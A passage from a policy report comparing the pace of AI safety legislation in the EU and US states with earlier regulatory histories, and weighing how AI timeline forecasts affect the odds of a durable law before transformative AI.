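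California's first attempt failed in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which the legislature had passed that year. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely and yearly outside audits. Newsom objected that it regulated models by size, regardless of their use, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

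He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year later. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Developers write their own plans, but they can be fined up to $1 million for breaking them.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated weaker terms before signing the bill in December, and she signed the final text in March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that the final version uses California's thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer has annual revenue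 above $500 million. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property.

New York kept some stricter requirements. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and sooner in some cases. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, large developers must also register with the state and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

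Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties and requires independent audits. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, developers will have to follow all three laws at the same time from January 2027.

| Measure | When it applies | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Keep documents, adopt a copyright policy and summarise training material; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce severe risks |
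| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | Manage risks, check data quality, keep records and allow human oversight |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, register, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents, pay for independent audits |
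| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Nothing enforceable |

The state laws resemble the Securities Act of 1933 more than the drug law of 1962. They make companies disclose risks, but no official has to approve a model before its release.

### Attempts to override the states

AI companies and the White House argue that different state rules slow the industry down. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption then failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and according to Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, even the order's supporters saw it as a stopgap until Congress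 acted.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. The proposal would have let states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection (*White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

The most serious proposal came in June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years in exchange for strong federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that large developers would have had to pay for an independent audit every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The audits and the limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress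 renewed them. Romano recommends such expiry dates for laws passed in a hurry, while Coffee would expect the industry to block the renewal. But the industry would also have had a reason to support renewal here, because without it the states would have regained their powers.

House Democrats rejected the draft federal AI bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills to avoid sending one bill through as many as eight committees. In July, they put the safety rules in a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act. As of September, none of the package had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

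*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, whose party won both chambers in November, is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws and may go ahead without Obernolte. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

Before the election, Leicht correctly predicted deadlock, reasoning that Democrats would gain by waiting. He expected a brief chance to pass a law in early 2027, but thought that by the end of that year presidential candidates would rather campaign on AI than settle it.

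The White House has meanwhile relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is not legally binding. Voluntary commitments can delay regulation, as the securities firms' 1995 framework did for derivatives. However, Congress still ordered a standard for automatic braking after carmakers had made a voluntary pledge on it.

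### Did AI law move twice as fast as data protection?

Percy and colleagues wrote in 2021 that AI appeared to be moving from general principles to EU regulation twice as fast as data protection had. They did not show how they arrived at the figure, and the dates they cite, unlike those in the table, are not equivalent. Their dates for data protection run from the OECD's guidelines of 1980 to the adoption of a law in 1995, while those for AI run from the OECD's principles of 2019 to a proposed law in 2021.

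| Interval | Data protection | AI | How many times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles to Commission proposal | 1980–1990, 10 years | 2019–2021, 2 years | 5 |
| OECD principles to adopted law | 1980–1995, 15 years | 2019–2024, 5 years | 3 |
| European Parliament's first call to adopted law | 1975–1995, 20 years | 2017–2024, 7 years | About 3 |
| OECD principles to full application | 1980–1998, 18 years | 2019–2028, 9 years | 2 |

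AI law moved faster on every measure, but its lead is smaller on measures that end closer to the date when companies must comply. The last row also assumes that the EU will not postpone the high-risk duties again.

Counting from the OECD's principles makes AI regulation look faster than it was. Sweden had regulated private databanks seven years before the OECD issued its data protection guidelines, whereas the AI principles came before any general AI law. Percy and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Counting from the Parliament's first call avoids this problem and still makes AI regulation almost three times as fast as data protection.

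A more serious objection is that the AI Act had earlier laws to copy. Its high-risk rules are modelled on EU product safety law, under which manufacturers check goods against technical standards before selling them. The GDPR had already introduced large fines based on worldwide turnover and applied EU rules to foreign companies. There was no earlier EU privacy law to adapt for the 1995 directive, and the Parliament of 1975 had little power to press its demand.

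The GDPR is a fairer comparison because it also built on existing law. The GDPR took four years from proposal to adoption, and the AI Act took three. Most of the AI Act's speed therefore seems to come from experience with earlier regulation rather than greater urgency about AI.

Percy and colleagues worried that moving so quickly would produce ineffective rules. The missing standards partly support this concern, since lawmakers set deadlines before anyone had worked out the technical details. But the chapter on general-purpose models took effect on time, even though it was the last major part to be written. It covers far fewer companies than the high-risk rules, and developers could use the code of practice without waiting for formal standards.

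### The four dates

The AI Act has come closest to passing the durability test. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause that would have covered the duties on general-purpose models, but those duties began the next month. The 2026 amendment also left them in place. A new Parliament and Commission have taken office since the Act was adopted, but the Commission president stayed the same, so this was a weak test of whether the Act can outlast a change of government. The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet, so they cannot yet pass the test.

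California's SB 53 has so far survived the federal threats from the defence bill, the executive order and the proposals of 2026. It has not yet been through a change of government, and a new governor takes office in January 2027. The New York and Illinois laws have survived the same federal threats, but neither has taken effect yet.

| Date | European Union | United States, frontier models |
|---|---|---|
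| Warning date | 2015: researchers sign an open letter on AI | 2015: researchers sign an open letter on AI |
| Advocacy date | 2017: European Parliament asks for a law | 2023: open letter asks governments to act |
| First-rule date | 2024: AI Act | 2025: California enacts SB 53 |
| Durable-law date | None yet (2024 if the AI Act lasts) | No federal law by late 2026 |
| Years from advocacy date to durable law | At least 9 (7 if the AI Act lasts) | At least 3 |
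| Years from warning date to durable law | At least 11 (9 if the AI Act lasts) | At least 11 |

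## What follows if transformative AI is only a few years away?

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. If it arrives by about 2030, a campaign started today will probably not win a lasting law before then. Governments would have to rely mainly on existing laws and on bills drafted before a crisis. If it arrives nearer 2050, slow coalition building has time to succeed.

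### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project, a research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. It published its newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much longer timelines, based on a survey in April and May of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events.

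| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target, not a forecast) |
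| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |

Some of the gap comes from these definitions. A company could automate its own research years before AI could do every office job at a reasonable price. The experts also had to say when most of their own panel would agree that the milestone had passed. They gave an 80 per cent chance of that happening before 2100, so their forecast implies roughly 40 per cent by 2050. But they also gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would rank with that of agriculture, or even the rise of humans.

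The November forecast relies heavily on one report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, under even their most aggressive model, this had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. METR's estimate is rough, and the organisation would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

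Their forecasts have also moved a lot within a year. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and estimated that real progress was 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. By November the group thought that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of that scenario.

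Critics disagree about whether such forecasts overestimate or underestimate AI progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

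In the institute's own survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The 2050 median therefore looks late, although a record of 18 months is little evidence about obstacles that might appear in the 2030s.

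### The chance of a durable law in four years

The following calculation is this report's own illustration. Suppose that durable laws arrive at random, at a constant rate, after a mean wait of m years. The chance that one arrives within t years is then

1 − e^(−t/m)

where e is about 2.718. Counting from the end of 2026 gives these results:

| Mean wait | By end of 2027 (1 year) | By end of 2030 (4 years) | By end of 2039 (13 years) | By end of 2050 (24 years) |
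|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 33% | 73% | 91% |
| 20 years | 5% | 18% | 48% | 70% |
| 40 years | 2% | 10% | 28% | 45% |

The mean wait in the five fields was 22 years, but that leaves out the unfinished American privacy campaign. If the chance of winning a law is the same every year, the standard way to include that campaign is to divide the total years campaigners have waited by the number of laws they won. The six campaigns have lasted 163 years in total and won five laws, which gives a mean wait of 32.6 years and about a 12 per cent chance of a law by the end of 2030.

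The formula wrongly gives a campaign the same chance in its first year as in its twentieth. None of the five fields produced a durable law within nine years of the advocacy date, so the table's figures are probably too high for a new campaign in ordinary times.

A crisis makes a new law more likely. Suppose the mean wait for a law is normally 20 years but drops to 2 years for the twelve months after a disaster. Over four years that include one such disaster, the chance of a law is 1 − e^(−(3/20 + 1/2)), or 48 per cent, compared with 18 per cent without it. If the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent, the overall chance of a law is 33 per cent. The 2-year figure is invented because there are too few cases to estimate it, but the example shows that the chance of a crisis can matter more than the historical average.

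The delay between enactment and enforcement, however, makes it less likely that a law will bind companies in time. If companies get two years to comply, a law has to pass by the end of 2028 to bind them by the end of 2030. With a mean wait of 20 years, that lowers the chance of a binding law by then from 18 to 10 per cent. A law that needs detailed agency rules could take longer, since the rules in GAO's small sample took about four years on average. Legislators can avoid much of this delay by writing the duties into the statute. California's SB 53, for example, took effect about three months after the governor signed it.

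Durability also matters less if the time is short. A rule that lasted until 2032 would still have applied during a transition in 2030, even if Congress repealed it later. The date of the first rule is therefore more relevant, and AI already has its first rules. But first rules tend to require little, such as one sentence on a cigarette pack.

### Can governments keep up?

Technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are not, and legal scholars call the growing gap the "pacing problem". It leaves some rules obsolete and some dangers unregulated. *Regulatory lags for New Technology* applied this idea to AI in 2013. Because governments respond over political cycles, AI could take off over five years or more without meaningful political control, especially if it made no obvious mistakes.

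The histories support the 2013 warning for new regulatory regimes but not for agencies that already have authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission published new trading rules five weeks after the flash crash of 2010. Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept thalidomide off the American market under a law that was more than twenty years old. The European Commission sent its first requests to AI developers within weeks of gaining its new powers in August 2026. Congress has created no comparable powers, so the warning now applies more to the United States than to the European Union.

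### Preparing for a crisis

The blogger gabsherm argues in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that existing proposals, relationships and reputations determine almost everything in a law passed during a crisis, and gives three examples. The bank rescue of 2008 grew out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. The Patriot Act of 2001 took up earlier surveillance proposals that had lacked political support. A 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks drew on recommendations that a commission had published nine months before the public learned of a major hack of the software company SolarWinds.

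These examples fit the history of drug safety and derivatives, but they make the task look easier than it is. The first two laws mainly gave the government money or powers that officials wanted. Only the cyberattack law mainly imposed a duty on private companies. Congress passed it more than a year after the hack, and the agency in charge did not propose the detailed reporting rule until 2024.

gabsherm also concedes that all three laws came from relationships inside government. Outsiders can succeed too, as the Environmental Defense Fund did with allowance trading and Elizabeth Warren did with the consumer bureau. But AI companies can prepare as well, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

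The policy researcher Anton Leicht thinks campaigners should also predict which crisis will come. His *Powerless Predictions* argues that AI policy depends almost entirely on brief openings, such as the first major misuse or the first visible wave of job losses. An organisation that expects job losses should ally itself with unions now, because nobody will trust it if it takes up the issue only when the layoffs begin. An organisation that predicts the wrong crisis may become nearly obsolete. Leicht accepts that risk because different organisations can prepare for different crises.

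Past campaigns depended less on accurate prediction than this suggests. Senator Kefauver's campaign began with drug prices, but his law passed because of birth defects. GAO correctly described the danger from derivatives dealers in 1994, but regulation took another 16 years. It is sensible for several groups to prepare for different crises, but a bill can be useful in a crisis its drafters did not foresee.

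### Did campaigners start too early?

Some advocates want AI safety organisations to immediately move staff and money from research to lobbying. They argue that basic measures such as independent audits need no further study, that people learn politics only by practising it, and that a mass movement might take three years to build. They also expect industry to oppose a serious bill whenever it appears, so they see no benefit in waiting.

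Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the campaign that followed ChatGPT's release in 2022. Most of the feared harms had not yet happened, so the proposed rules would have imposed visible costs immediately in return for benefits that might come later. People who warned about AI-designed pathogens lost credibility when early evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. After the fight over California's SB 1047, the bill's opponents also knew each other and could quickly regroup.

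Leicht would have concentrated on building expert bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which could advise governments once the harm was easier to see. He admits this argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without a smaller disaster first.

Later events count against part of his argument. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws since SB 1047 was defeated. Expert bodies were also subject to politics, as the US government narrowed the mission of its AI Safety Institute. Tobacco companies organised against the science seven years before health charities wrote to President Kennedy, so waiting to propose a law does not stop opponents from organising.

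Genetic engineering supports Leicht better, since Congress lost interest in a law once scientists' early fears eased.

The case for moving resources out of research is also weaker than the case for lobbying now. In 1966 Congress could give regulators five months to issue car safety standards because researchers and government buyers had already developed them. The EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI largely because nobody had finished the technical standards. More lobbying would not have produced those standards, so advocates who want a law to work quickly need some researchers to develop the standards it depends on.

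### Early choices that are hard to undo

Governor Newsom commissioned a group of academics to advise California after he vetoed SB 1047. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the group (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) concluded that early choices can shape a technology for decades and that the opportunity to make them does not last.

The main example is the internet, whose designers built it for a small group of users who trusted each other. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted him but did not order structural repairs, and the weaknesses carried over into the commercial internet.

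This example is mostly about engineering, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers can test models in isolation and have more control over their release. The histories of tobacco and acid rain are closer comparisons for law. The 1965 cigarette labeling law blocked stronger state warnings, and the clean-air rules of the 1970s left old power plants lightly controlled until the 1990s.

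Early rules last, including their mistakes. It took ten years and a financial crisis for Congress to reverse its 2000 exemption for derivatives. If transformative AI is close, there may be no time to correct a bad law. A weak federal law that overrode state AI laws in 2027 could remain in force throughout the years that matter most.

### If there are decades left

The experts' median estimate of 2050 leaves 24 years, longer than the median wait of 20 years in the five fields. That gives advocates time to lose several votes, wait for a friendlier Congress and win over companies whose interests change, as happened with tobacco. They can also learn from weak first laws.

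Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case progress is slower. By this test, drafting bills and getting to know legislative staff are worthwhile, because they are useful both in a crisis next year and in a campaign that lasts until 2045. A mass movement that takes three years to build depends on the longer forecasts being right.

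### Another year or two

The hacking incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that came to light in July 2026 were the kind of obvious mistakes that, according to the 2013 notes, a fast transition might avoid. But they were weak focusing events. The direct victims were organisations rather than the public, and by December Congress had passed no law in response, whereas it passed the 1962 drug law within 87 days of the thalidomide story. The near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 is a closer match, since it also exposed a real danger without hurting many voters.

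Unusually for an industry leader, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down to allow "an extra year or two". According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, he has since published a second essay that sets out five elements for AI legislation. Lifland and colleagues want to go further and pause the whole industry, then reach an international agreement.

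In the earlier fields, industry support came before the law but did not determine when it passed. American CFC producers endorsed international limits one year before the Montreal Protocol. Philip Morris supported FDA regulation for about eight years before Congress enacted it. AI companies have so far signed only a voluntary accord.

The median wait for a durable law is 20 years, so moving the deadline from 2030 to 2032 adds only a tenth of that time. In the illustrative calculation, with a mean wait of 20 years, the extra two years raise the chance of a new law only from 18 to 26 per cent.

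Slowing AI development would do more for laws that already exist. The EU's duties for high-risk systems and Illinois's audit requirement start in late 2027 and 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, nearly all of these requirements will start too late to affect how companies build it. If a slowdown delayed its arrival until 2029, the requirements would already be in force.
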